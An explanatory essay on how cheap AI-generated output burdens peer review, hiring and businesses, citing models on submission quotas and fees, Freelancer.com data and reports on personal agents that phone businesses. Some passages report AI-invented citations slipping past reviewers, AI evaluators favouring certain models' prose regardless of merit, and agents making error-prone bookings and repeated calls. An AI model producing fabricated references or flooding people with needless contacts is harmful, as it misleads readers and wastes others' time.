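Reviewers were becoming harder to find long before ChatGPT. Achim notes that at six ecology and evolution journals, the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015. Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, give several reasons. The number of published papers has grown by about 5% a year since 1952, faster than the number of university researchers, and more of those researchers are on short-term contracts. Reviewing used to offer an early look at unpublished work, which anyone can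 now get from sites like arXiv. An emailed invitation is also easier to ignore than a handwritten note.

AI is more closely linked to the recent rise in submissions. If Elsevier's submissions had grown by 5% in 2025, it would have received about 3.7 million papers, half a million fewer than it did. But publishers can also grow by adding journals, and a rejected paper counts again each time its author tries another journal. Dahl says that ScholarOne's data cannot show how much of the surge is due to AI. The best evidence comes from one management journal, *Organization Science*, where submissions rose by 42% after ChatGPT's release. *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap* (Lawford, 2026) reports that most of the increase came from papers with a lot of AI-generated text, which editors were much more likely to reject without peer review.

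Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, estimated how much more authors produce when they use AI. They analysed 2.1 million papers posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law). To identify words that AI uses more often than people do, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared the rewrites with the originals. They counted authors as AI users from their first abstract that looked AI-assisted, and compared these authors' output with that of similar authors who showed no sign of using AI.

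After adopting AI, authors posted 36.2% more papers on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions increased their output the most, by 43% to 89% depending on the site, compared with 24% to 46% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. This suggests that much of the increase came from people who had previously lost a lot of time to writing in English.

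These estimates may be too high. Someone who posts six papers in a year has more chances to be identified as an AI user than someone who posts two, so a productive spell could look like a result of using AI. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and don't claim to show causation. On the other hand, their data end in mid-2024, before agents could do much of the research as well as the writing.

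They also tested whether complex prose still indicates good research. They measured complexity by sentence and word length, and counted a paper as better if a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published it by June 2024. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication for papers written without AI, but a lower chance for AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for all 7,243 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference.

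An editor who uses elegant prose as a shortcut for judging quality will now pick the wrong papers from a growing share of submissions, though AI-assisted papers aren't necessarily worse on average. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may rely on an author's reputation and university instead, which would hurt many of the researchers whom AI had helped to write in English.

### How poor reviewing attracts more papers

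Bergstrom and Gross built a mathematical model to show how a rise in submissions can sustain itself. An elite journal has room for a fixed number of papers, and a much larger journal publishes everything else. Authors have a rough idea of how good their own papers are. Submitting to the elite journal costs them c, which includes the delay if it says no, and publication there is worth an extra v. If a is the chance of acceptance, an author submits when

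a × v > c, or a > c / v.

Suppose publication is worth five times the effort of submitting, so that authors submit if they have more than a 20% chance of acceptance. With careful reviewers, a mediocre paper has a 10% chance, so its author doesn't submit it. Then submissions rise for some other reason. Editors ask their best reviewers to do more, or turn to people who know the subject less well, and the reviews become less accurate. The mediocre paper now has a 25% chance, so its author submits it, which adds to the load that made the reviews less accurate.

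AI can start this process by making submissions easier to prepare. If c fell by half, authors would submit any paper with more than a 10% chance of acceptance. In practice c would fall by less, because AI doesn't shorten the delay. The model assumes each author has only one paper, so it leaves out the extra papers that Kusumegi and colleagues found.

Jessica (2026) calls this feedback a "review death spiral" in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*. She mentions ACL, a language-technology conference whose latest round drew more than 17,000 submissions, up from about 10,000. But the process does not have to end in collapse. In Bergstrom and Gross's model, submissions settle at a higher level, and after a temporary surge they gradually return to their previous level.

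The link between load and accuracy may also be weaker than the model assumes. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) describes an experiment on how often reviewers disagree at NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference. When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with five times as many submissions, reviewers disagreed at the same rate. Each reviewer's load may not have grown much, though, because a conference can recruit reviewers from its growing number of authors. A small journal whose submissions nearly double in a year probably can't add reviewers as easily.

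Resubmission increases the burden. In an extreme version of the model, authors know exactly how good their papers are and can try as many elite journals as they like. Only authors with the best papers submit, and they keep going until a journal accepts them. The only effect of the rejections along the way is to discourage everyone else from submitting. Journals could avoid some of this work by forwarding their reviews when an author submits to another journal, as *PLOS Biology* does.

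Desk rejection saves reviewers' time too. In the model with a single elite journal, it leaves authors, reviewers and readers better off. When several journals share the same reviewers, however, each journal gets the full benefit of a review, while the reviewer's fatigue also affects the other journals. Bergstrom and Gross therefore expect journals to send too many papers out for review. Journals are at least improving. Dahl reports 2.49 desk rejections per accepted paper in 2025, up from 1.69 in 2022.

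### How cheaper research can reduce verified knowledge

Achim models a problem that would arise even if the number of researchers stayed the same. In the model, researchers know how good their own work is, but the editor can observe only its scope, meaning how ambitious and extensive it is. The editor announces how thoroughly reviewers will check studies of each scope. Reviewers then decide how much time to volunteer, and they volunteer more when an hour of reviewing establishes more knowledge.

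The editor would like to save the most thorough reviews for the strongest research. Weaker researchers would like those reviews too, because a finding is worth more to its author once reviewers have confirmed it. They stay away only if

value to them of the deeper review ≤ extra cost of producing a larger study.

Suppose a weaker researcher would work up to 40 extra hours to get the deeper review, but a larger study would take her 60 more hours, so she submits a small one. If AI cuts the extra work to six hours, she produces the larger study too.

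The editor could demand ten times as much extra material, which would again take 60 hours to produce, but reviewers would have to check all of it. She could instead make the deeper review less attractive by checking strong work less thoroughly and weak work more thoroughly until the difference was worth less than six hours of work. Or she could give up and treat every paper alike. Achim proves that once research takes little enough effort to produce, reducing that effort further doesn't increase the verified knowledge gained per hour of reviewing, and may decrease it, even if the editor chooses the best of these responses.

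In a simplified example, a journal receives 20 strong papers and 80 weak ones. Its reviewers volunteer 200 hours, and a proper check takes ten. If the editor can pick out the strong papers, the reviewers check all 20 and confirm 20 good findings. If all the papers look alike and she picks 20 at random, they confirm about four, so each good finding takes 50 hours of review instead of ten. Some reviewers may then decide to spend their time on other things. If the total falls to 150 hours, the journal confirms only about three findings. Achim's editor can sometimes preserve a useful distinction between papers, which would reduce the loss.

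The result depends on the editor not knowing which papers are good. If she could observe quality, making research easier to produce would never reduce verified knowledge, and might increase it. The decline can also stop, because once the editor treats all papers alike, making research even easier to produce has no further effect. The decline continues indefinitely only under extra conditions, in which larger studies with lighter checks give stronger research an advantage in being reviewed.

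Better tools for checking would also help. Achim assumes that AI reduces the effort of producing research but not the effort of reviewing it. This is reasonable for judging whether a result is important, but less so for finding mistakes in calculations or code. If a computer has checked a mathematical proof, reviewers don't have to search it for errors. Even if less knowledge is verified, society may still be better off, because researchers spend less time producing papers.

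Nobody knows whether research has become easy enough to produce for the decline to begin. The ScholarOne figures can't settle this, because reviewers became less willing to review before AI could have been the reason, and their total output seems to have held steady until 2024. Kusumegi and colleagues' finding about prose fits Achim's account better, but prose is easier to imitate than the scope of a study, so it would be expected to stop being a reliable sign of quality first.

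### When a quota beats a fee

A journal that receives more papers than it can review can limit how many each author submits or charge a fee for each one. Suppose it has time to review four papers, and two researchers, Ana and Ben, have four each. The table shows what each paper is worth in dollars, both to its author and to science. Ana's are worth $900, $800, $700 and $200, and Ben's are worth $400, $300, $200 and $100. The authors know these values but the journal does not. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that authors submit every paper that is worth more to them than the fee.

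| | Ana submits | Ben submits | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota of two papers each | $900, $800 | $400, $300 | $2,400 |
| $350 fee, both have research budgets | $900, $800, $700 | $400 | $2,800 |
| $170 fee, Ana pays from her own pocket | $900 | $400, $300, $200 | $1,800 |

When both have research budgets, the fee does better because it lets Ana submit her third paper, which is better than any of Ben's. In the last row, every dollar matters five times as much to Ana as to Ben. The journal must lower the fee to $170 to fill its four places, but this feels to Ana as $850 would to Ben. Three of the four places go to Ben's weaker papers, so the quota does better.

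Lawford analyses the same trade-off for many authors. Each has M finished papers of varying quality, and the quota allows K of them. In the simplest version, authors differ only in how much a fee bothers them, and the fee doesn't drive anyone out altogether. The quota then selects papers at least as good as those selected by a fee that produces the same amount of reviewing when

(standard deviation of fee sensitivity ÷ its mean)² ≥ K / ((M − K)(M + 1)).

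When each author has ten papers and the quota is two, the quota does better than the fee if authors' sensitivity to the fee varies by more than about 15% of its average. Researchers' budgets surely differ by more than that. If the differences are large enough, the fee stops some authors from submitting at all. In one of Lawford's examples, authors have 12 papers each and half of them are 50% more sensitive to the fee than the others, which is enough to exclude that half. The average value of a reviewed paper, on a scale from zero to one, is 0.83 under the fee and 0.88 under the quota.

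A quota also makes authors choose among their own papers. If AI lets them finish ten papers of the usual quality instead of five, the average value of the two they submit rises from 0.75 to 0.86, and reviewers have no more to read. This requires authors to know which of their papers are best, but not whether a journal or conference will accept them. Authors are poor at predicting acceptance. In one survey that Lawford cites, the median author expected a 70% chance when the true rate was about 25%. But they seem much better at ranking their own work. At ICML, a machine-learning conference, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did.

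Economists still disagree about submission fees. *One prompt, one paper* (Achim, Lopez-Lira and Seyfi, 2026) shows that well-chosen fees can prevent the losses from a flood of AI-assisted submissions. They ask how large the fee and the journal's reviewing capacity should be, whereas Lawford fixes the amount of reviewing and asks which papers should get it. Bergstrom and Gross are more sceptical, because fees favour authors at rich institutions and good authors might move to a cheaper journal. Achim adds that a flat fee discourages people from submitting at all but doesn't stop weak researchers from imitating strong ones. A fee that rose with the scope of a study could stop this imitation.

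Actual fees are probably too low to test any of this. Fourie (2026) reports in *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* that only 118 of the 600 highest-ranked economics journals charge for submission. The median fee among them is $125, and fees are about 1% of what acceptance is worth to an author. By itself, such a fee would discourage only papers with less than a 1% chance of acceptance. Journals also normally keep the fee even when a paper is excellent, whereas the recipient of a welcome message can return an attention bond.

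### Limits now in force

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions per calendar month. The limit is meant to discourage thin papers and "salami" papers, in which authors slice one study into several. 闻乐 (2026), writing for a Chinese technology outlet, explains that a rejected paper counts toward the limit because moderators have already spent time on it. An older limit of three active submissions at a time still applies.

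The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies only to the person who submits, so co-authors can take turns. A team of five could post ten papers a month. The limit might still restrain people who submit many papers alone, which AI has made much easier.

Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv has limited the pace of science to what its volunteers have time to moderate, when researchers with AI and automated laboratories can honestly produce results much faster. The objection is fair in the case of such researchers, who may have to hold back good papers. But volunteers have to moderate whatever these researchers submit, and the old rules didn't limit how much of the volunteers' time they could use. Boboris describes the limit as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

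arXiv also has rules aimed at careless work. According to CERN Courier (2026), authors risk a one-year suspension if a paper contains clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as citations to papers that don't exist. This rule suits arXiv's moderators well, because one invented reference is enough and they don't have to judge the rest of the paper. In computer science, arXiv accepts review articles and position papers only after peer review elsewhere, as The Decoder reports. That saves moderators' time but leaves the work to a journal's or conference's reviewers.

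Lawford lists similar limits at several journals. *The Accounting Review* allows an author eight new submissions in any 24 months. From January 2027 the *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* will allow three a year, counting every listed author, which avoids the loophole at arXiv but could discourage collaboration. In July 2026 *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* adopted an annual quota that adjusts for co-authorship. Its submissions had tripled in a year, and many people had sent it four to six papers within a week or two. ICLR has announced per-author limits for its 2027 conference.

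Most of these rules are too new to have shown clear results, but the *California Management Review* introduced submission fees in September 2026 because its existing caps had not held back the increase in submissions. Based on Lawford's model, the reason may be that a cap limits how much each author can submit but not how many authors submit, as with the pull requests to click.

The US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, has accepted at most six grant applications a year from each lead researcher since 25 September 2025. It also refuses applications that AI has substantially developed. It had previously received more than 40 applications from one researcher in a single round. Few researchers ever applied more than six times a year, so the limit doesn't affect most of them and can't do much about a general rise in applications.

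*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) proposes an alternative to quotas, in which authors first rank short summaries of one another's papers and only the promising papers go on to full review. In its simulations, a paper ranked between the top 3% and the top 10% still has about a 90% chance of acceptance when these quick rankings are twice as noisy as a full review. But the simulations leave out much of the trouble that AI may cause, because they contain no low-effort papers and assume that authors don't mark down their rivals.

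### What to do with papers nobody has time to read

A journal that still has too many papers can reject some unread or have an AI system screen them. Fourie compares the two policies by how much readers can learn from a journal's approval. In his running example, reviewers read a quarter of the papers and judge them perfectly. Of the rest, an AI screen would pass 75% of the good papers and 20% of the bad ones.

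Suppose 400 out of 800 papers are good. If the journal rejects everything its reviewers can't reach, it accepts 100 papers, all good, but 300 of the 700 it rejects (43%) are also good. If the AI screens the papers reviewers can't reach, the journal accepts 385 papers, of which 84% are good, and only 18% of the papers it rejects are good. The share of good papers is therefore 57 percentage points higher among accepted papers than among rejected ones without the screen, and 66 points higher with it. Readers learn more from an acceptance in the second case, even though the journal accepts 60 bad papers.

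With these error rates, the answer changes if fewer than 41% of submissions are good, and approval is then more informative when unread papers are rejected. A large increase in careless papers would therefore strengthen the case for rejecting papers unread, which would hurt authors whose good work nobody reads.

Authors can also use the same AI tools to find and fix whatever the screen would catch. If this is easy, every paper passes, and the screen no longer separates good papers from bad. In that case, if fewer than half of submissions are good, approval is more informative when unread papers are rejected. Human reviewers are harder to prepare for because, in Fourie's model, they judge a paper's contribution, which such fixes don't improve.

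### Reviewers who hand the work to AI

Reviewers can use AI too, and 53% told Silverchair that they do, mostly without guidance from publishers. That figure includes people who use it only to tidy their wording, so it doesn't show how many use it to judge papers.

Hakobyan (2026), in *Buying the Right to Monitor*, models a reviewer's choice. Suppose the deadlines and paperwork that come with accepting an invitation are a burden of two units, and a convincing report earns five units of goodwill from the editor. Reading the paper properly also takes effort, which varies evenly between zero and ten units across 100 potential reviewers. Without AI, a reviewer accepts only if the effort is below 5 − 2 = 3, so thirty people accept, and all of them read the paper.

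Now suppose a reviewer can submit an AI-written report that earns a share γ of the goodwill. This is worth 5γ − 2 to the reviewer, which is positive once γ passes 0.4. At that point all 100 accept, but only the original 30 read the paper. As AI reports become more convincing, some of those 30 stop reading too, because a real review is worthwhile only if it takes less than 5(1 − γ) in effort. When γ reaches 0.8, only ten still read, and an editor who picks two reviewers at random has a 19% chance of getting at least one real review.

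If reviewers had AI write their reports, editors would see more invitations accepted while the reviews became less useful. That had not happened by 2024, when reviewers on ScholarOne accepted 22% of invitations. Perhaps AI reports were not yet convincing enough, or most researchers still felt obliged either to read a paper or to decline to review it.

Hakobyan recommends that editors check for AI-written reviews and accept a larger share of papers. Stricter selection would make authors spend more time polishing their papers without making the reviews more informative. Better checks would restore some real reviewing, but authors would then polish more, since careful readers notice presentation. A higher acceptance rate would compensate them for the extra work.

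These conclusions assume that an AI-written report contains no information about the paper, but some AI reports do find real errors. Even so, an editor gains nothing by waiting weeks for a reviewer to forward one, because the journal could produce the same report itself in minutes. An editor invites a reviewer to get that person's judgment, and a report that only imitates that judgment may let a bad paper through. Dahl's example is a citation that the author's AI invented and that a reviewer relying on AI never notices.

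### Reviewers who had not agreed to a test

In early 2025 three companies, Sakana, Intology and Autoscience, submitted papers written by their AI systems to workshops at ICLR. Sakana had told the conference's organisers in advance and obtained the reviewers' consent. The other two had not, and several academics accused them of using volunteers as free labour to test and advertise their products.

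The reviewers had agreed to read whatever the workshops received, so these papers were less of an intrusion than the AI Village's emails to strangers. Reviewing them probably took little time, too. If three reviewers spent three hours each on a paper, that was nine hours, or $270 at $30 an hour. But people review without pay because they want to help other researchers and improve the literature. If a company submits a paper mainly to find out whether its system can pass, most of the benefit goes to the company.

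A fair test requires reviewers not to know which papers AI has written, but they can still agree to the test beforehand. Sakana's reviewers knew that some of the papers might be AI-generated, but not which ones. The warning may have made them more suspicious than usual and the test slightly harder to pass. A company that wanted to avoid this could have hired experts to review a mixture of human and AI papers, for a few hundred dollars each.

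## Job applications that no longer show effort

An employer who receives too many job applications can save time by leaving some unread, but lost information is harder to make up for. If a good letter takes no effort to write, the employer learns little about the applicant from it, however quickly she can read it. In Achim's model, journal editors lose information in a similar way when weaker researchers can easily imitate an ambitious study.

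### Why tailored letters were informative

Suppose two people want a job that is worth $100 more to each of them than their next best option. One is keen, knows the work and has already read about the employer, so a letter tailored to this job would take effort she values at $20. The other applies for every job he sees and would have to study the field first, which would take effort he values at $120. If the employer hires whoever sends a tailored letter, only the keen applicant writes one, because the effort would outweigh the other's $100 gain from the job. The economist Michael Spence analysed this kind of signal in 1973.

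Now suppose AI can write either letter for a few cents. Both applicants send one, and the employer has to pick at random. The table covers a case where the keen applicant's work is worth $300 more to the employer than the other's.

| Average gain | Letters cost $20 and $120 | Letters cost almost nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Keen applicant | $80 | $50 |
| Indifferent applicant | $0 | $50 |
| Employer | $300 | $150 |
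| Together | $380 | $250 |

If the second letter takes five minutes to read and the employer's time is worth $30 an hour, reading it costs her $2.50, much less than the $150 she loses by not knowing whom to hire.

The old system was wasteful too, since the keen applicant spent $20 to prove something she already knew. *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes this as a rat race, in which skilled workers put in more effort than they would if employers could see their skill. In its model, AI leads the most skilled workers to put in more effort.

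The example also assumes that the applicant who finds the letter easy to write is the better worker. If the other applicant is an excellent programmer who writes slowly in English, the employer used to hire the wrong person every time, and picking at random is an improvement.

### What changed on Freelancer.com

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, compared job applications on Freelancer.com from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Employers on the site advertise short jobs, and workers reply with a price and a written proposal. The data run from January 2021 to July 2024 and cover 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250.

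The researchers measured tailoring by having a language model answer nine questions about each proposal and give each answer up to two points. Five questions asked whether the worker had engaged with the particular job, for example by showing that they understood its goal. The other four covered skills, experience, English and tone, and counted half as much. Proposals that workers had copied almost entirely from their other applications got no points for tailoring. In a small check, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

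Before ChatGPT, a score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Employers had good reason to value the score, because workers who spent longer on an application wrote more tailored proposals and, once hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. This effort was informative even though the average application took only about a minute and a half.

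From late March 2024, the same improvement was worth only $15, and the score no longer predicted how well the job went. The time workers spent still predicted this, but employers can't see it. Average scores had risen from 5.2 to 7.5 out of 18, and to 11.9 for proposals written with an AI tool that Freelancer.com introduced in April 2023. Scores also varied more than before, but employers could no longer learn much about the workers from the differences.

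*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examined the launch of that tool, using 5.8 million applications on the same site. It measured tailoring by how closely a proposal's important words matched the job advertisement's. After the launch, the link between tailoring and hearing back from an employer weakened by 52%. It weakened by 70% for proposals written with the tool and by 36% for the rest, so people who still wrote their own proposals got less credit for tailoring them. Employers relied more on workers' reputations, which may make it harder for newcomers to get started.

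Most workers sent the tool's drafts with little or no editing, but they were more likely to receive an offer when they spent longer on a draft. Cui and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared applications from the same worker, although this doesn't prove that the editing caused the offers.

### Who loses when employers can't tell

Galdin and Silbert used the data from before ChatGPT to build a model of the market and simulated what would happen if tailored proposals took no effort to write and gave employers no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. Workers as a group were 4% worse off, even though they no longer spent time on proposals, while employers were slightly better off.

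In the example with two applicants, the employer lost the most. But on Freelancer.com, so many workers competed for each job that employers paid lower prices, which made up for the worse work. Able workers also tended to need higher pay, so they struggled to compete on price alone. Employers hired the workers who were both most able and most expensive 24% less often.

The simulation overstates what had happened by 2024, when employers still valued tailoring more than half as much as before. It also leaves out any time employers spent on extra applications, because it keeps the number of applicants at its earlier level. More seriously, the model estimates workers' ability largely from the effort they put into applications. A brilliant programmer who put little effort into her proposals would count as less able, so the model can't show how much she gains when AI writes them for her.

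### Good workers who write badly

Other studies suggest that such people do gain. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton studied an older kind of writing assistance that did not generate text. According to Cui and colleagues, it improved workers' chances of getting a job without making employers less satisfied. If clumsy writing reliably indicated poor work, more of those employers should have been disappointed. This fits Galdin and Silbert's data, in which employers valued tailoring before ChatGPT but showed no clear preference for more general qualities such as good English. Employers may therefore lose little information when a tool corrects a worker's English, but a tool that writes the whole proposal hides how much effort the worker made.

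Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, tested how well people can judge applicants who use AI. They asked 343 people to write cover letters or pitches for start-ups, in a field where they had experience and in one where they had none. Everyone wrote first without ChatGPT and then with it. A separate group of 801 people with hiring or investing experience estimated how likely each writer was to have worked in the field. They knew which writers could use ChatGPT.

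ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4% to 9%. They found it harder to tell who the experts were, but they weren't simply mistaking polish for expertise, because they still thought that 45% of the writers had experience. They would also pay about $2 more than the $37 they would otherwise pay for a background check or market research. The size of the effect depends on the measure. Evaluators clearly became less certain, but their average squared error rose by only about 1%, which could easily be chance.

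The result differed for writers from countries where English is not the main language. ChatGPT improved the experts' texts more than the non-experts', and evaluators judged these writers more accurately on one of two measures. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that experts know their field's English vocabulary, which helps them guide ChatGPT even if their general English is weak.

Better cover letters do not always lead to interviews. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which AI improved weaker applicants' letters the most but did not lead to more invitations. Most of the improvement was in standard passages that had little influence on recruiters. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on good letters written by people, but this helps those writers only if recruiters can tell which letters people wrote.

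### More applications for the same jobs

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues consider what happens to markets when agents search, negotiate and apply for jobs on people's behalf. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who explained the organisation of firms by the costs of using markets. Agents reduce those costs for each user, but they can flood employers with customised applications and make it harder to choose the right person. The paper's 2025 draft said that applications that took little effort had already caused "excessive congestion" in the labour market.

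Suppose 100 people compete for ten jobs and each applies for three. Each employer gets 30 applications, and each person has about a 10% chance of a job. Anyone who applies for six jobs instead roughly doubles their chance. But if everyone does so, each employer gets 60 applications and each person's chance is back to 10%.

The average Freelancer.com job in Galdin and Silbert's sample received 29 applications before ChatGPT's release and 63 afterwards. Employers were about as likely to hire somebody as before, so each application's chance of success fell by 55%. AI may not explain most of the increase in applications. Each worker sent only 23% more, but there were 76% more workers for each job. Some of them may have joined because AI made proposals easier to write, but the data can't show how many.

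Employers limited the time they spent by leaving most of the extra applications unconsidered. Galdin and Silbert estimate from clicks that employers considered about 17 applications per job, up from 12, and left 46 unconsidered, up from 17. Applicants had no similar way to limit their time. They spent an average of 65 seconds on each application instead of 88, but they sent so many more that together they spent roughly 68 minutes on each job instead of 43.

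Employers can waste applicants' time too. According to Cui and colleagues, Wiles and Horton found that when employers had AI help writing job advertisements, they posted more of them but made no more matches. Applicants then had more advertisements to answer without any more work being available.

### Fees and limited signals

An application fee would reduce the number of applications, but it can't replace the information in a tailored letter. In the example with two applicants, a $30 fee costs both of them the same, and each would pay it for an even chance of gaining $100. The letter distinguished them because writing it was a greater burden for the indifferent applicant. A fee would also be hardest on people without a job, and an employer who kept the money could profit from advertising jobs that don't exist.

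Freelancer.com already charges people who apply often. When the AI tool launched, free members could apply for six jobs a month, while $8.95 a month bought access to the tool and 100 applications, or about nine cents each. If two jobs in five lead to a hire, as Galdin and Silbert estimate, an average application brings in about 70 cents before the cost of doing the work. The charge is therefore too low to deter most applicants.

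A limited preference signal might work better. Suppose a job site lets each person mark two applications a month as favourites. A keen applicant would mark this job, while someone who sends 60 applications has no particular reason to use one of his two marks here, so the employer can start with the marked applications. Marking an application takes no effort, but a mark used on one job can't be used on another. An AI agent can't get an applicant more marks unless it can open more accounts.

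The marks would help less at famous employers, which nearly everyone would choose. They would also show an applicant's interest but not her ability, so the most interested applicant may be unable to do the work. Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter* treats interest and ability as separate things that applicants try to signal.

Shahidi and colleagues suggest that agents could also learn what applicants and employers want, rank thousands of options for them and let an algorithm match the two sides. This would save a lot of reading, but an employer's agent would still need a way to find out who is good at the job.

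### Tests and interviews

If employers have AI read the letters, an applicant might gain more from using a model the AI prefers than from being well suited to the job. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) finds that such systems prefer some models' writing regardless of the candidate's quality.

Testing applicants on the work itself is more direct, provided that an agent can't take the test for them. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) argues that tests without AI may restore a signal's value. It also cites a drawback of banning AI. After Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned AI-generated content, answers showed more expertise but fewer people took part.

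Unpaid tests can also take up a lot of applicants' time. If 60 people each spend an hour on one, they give up $1,800 worth of time at $30 an hour, while an employer who marks the tests automatically spends almost nothing. Testing only five finalists would reduce that $1,800 to $150. Galdin and Silbert suggest short trial contracts instead, which would let employers learn about workers on the job.

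AI systems can now also conduct interviews. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabarian and Henkel at a firm that received 70,884 applications. The researchers randomly assigned applicants to an AI or a human interviewer, or let them choose, and human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. AI interviews led to more job offers, and more applicants started work and stayed at least for a short time.

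*Better Together* (2025) finds that AI interviews are most informative about candidates with short track records, who lose out when employers rely on reputation. Candidates do not drop out at random, which suggests that finishing the interview shows motivation. If so, the interview shows effort much as the tailored letter did, by taking up the applicant's time. Both experiments covered junior technical jobs, and the paper predicts smaller benefits elsewhere.

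When people conducted the interviews, the employer's costs limited how many applicants she invited. An AI system can interview all 63 applicants for an average job on Freelancer.com. At 20 minutes each, the applicants would together spend 21 hours, worth $630, competing for a job that pays $108. If the employer had to pay each applicant $10 for the interview, she would have good reason to invite only the few she might hire.

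## Personal agents that contact businesses, and machines that answer

An employer with an AI interviewer can use up hours of applicants' time at almost no cost. Consumers now have agents that can do the same to businesses.

Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in August 2026. Veiga (2026) reported in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts by 21 October. OpenAI followed in September with Dots, agents that browse the web, send emails and make purchases through the accounts their owners connect. Dots first required a $100-a-month plan, but OpenAI extended them to $20 subscribers on 2 December, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026). Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that Dots will soon have their own email addresses.

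On 17 November Google made the task mode of its Gemini app free in six countries and let it phone businesses in the United States, though calling isn't available in five states. The app has more than a billion monthly users, according to *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026). A few days earlier, Meta had announced that Muse could phone American businesses for paying subscribers.

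GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026) explains how a Gemini call works. The user first sees the number Gemini will ring and the information it will share, and can add limits, such as accepting a table at 7:30 but not one outdoors. Whoever answers hears that Google's AI assistant is calling on a recorded line. If the business asks for something outside the approved plan, Gemini ends the call and reports back. Josh Woodward, the Google executive who announced the feature, used it to get his car serviced. Gemini phoned two dealerships at once, waited on hold and booked a time in under five minutes, according to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026). Staff at the other dealership may have spent a few minutes on a customer who went elsewhere.

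### What businesses report

User numbers count the people who could send an agent, so they don't measure how many calls businesses get. In October Kishan Chetan, who runs customer-service software at Salesforce, predicted that personal agents would create more contact-centre traffic than they saved. He reasoned that agents can wait on hold without getting impatient, can ring several phone companies in the time a person takes to dial one, and may call about a late order every few hours until it ships. But Rijo (2026), in *Salesforce says personal AI agents will add call center traffic*, found no survey, sample or call figures behind the forecast. Chetan also acknowledged that most of what agents do so far needs no phone call, and Salesforce sells the answering agents he recommends.

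Restaurants have said the most about these agents so far. Amanda Signorelli, co-owner of the Golden Steer in New York, said that AI bookings were the most likely to contain errors or end in a cancellation. *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts* (Barmann, 2026) gives the example of a table for five booked for a party of two. In Britain, Dave Strauss of the restaurant Bouchon Racine took a call from a realistic voice that said it was an AI when he asked. He told it never to call again, according to *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants* (Faisal, 2026). It is unclear whose agent called, because Meta had only just launched Muse in Britain, and the calling features that Meta and Google announced in November were for American businesses.

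These are individual managers' impressions, and managers with a bad experience are more likely to talk to journalists. The 84 surges in demand on public services described earlier are better documented, but in nearly all of them a person sent the AI-written text, so they provide little evidence about agents that make the contact themselves.

In September, Meta tested having people in a call centre make some of its Muse AI agent's calls, as Koebler (2026) reported in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*. These calls take up a paid caller's time as well as the recipient's, which would have given Meta a reason to limit their number. That reason largely disappears when an automated voice makes the calls.

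### Large companies that keep customers waiting

One argument for these agents is that companies have been wasting their customers' time for decades. Suppose 1,000 people phone a company every day and each waits 20 minutes. At $30 an hour, they lose $10,000 worth of time a day. If ten more staff could almost clear the queue for $2,400 a day, hiring them would be worthwhile overall. But the company doesn't bear the cost of the waiting, so it saves the $2,400 by not hiring them.

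Making customers wait can also earn a company money. A customer who has paid $12 too much won't spend half an hour, worth $15 to her, getting it back. Shahidi and colleagues argue more generally that some firms profit from customers' limited time and attention, for example when people choose phone contracts that don't suit how much they call. They expect agents to make this harder. If an agent can wait at almost no cost, the customer claims her $12. The company also spends $2.50 on a five-minute call, which gives it more reason to bill correctly.

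The same argument doesn't justify every call. An agent that rings every four hours about an order that is ten days late makes 60 calls. At five minutes each, they take five hours of staff time, worth $150, and most produce no news. A large company can avoid these calls by publishing each order's status where agents can read it, which is fairly cheap because thousands of customers will use the same page.

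A business can also make itself harder for agents to deal with. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that firms may counteract agents by making their prices more confusing. A company could also add a security check that only the customer herself can pass, so she would have to make the call herself.

### A shop with two people

A garage run by two people gains nothing from a queue on the phone. Whoever answers has to stop repairing a car.

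Suppose customers used to phone two garages for a quote and their agents now phone ten. The number of cars that need repairs hasn't changed, so the average garage takes ten calls for each job it gets instead of two. If each call takes four minutes and staff time costs $30 an hour, the calls cost the garage $20 per job instead of $4. Some customers will find a better price, and good new garages will attract business more easily. But garages will probably add much of the extra $16 to their customers' bills, including the bills of those who still phone for themselves.

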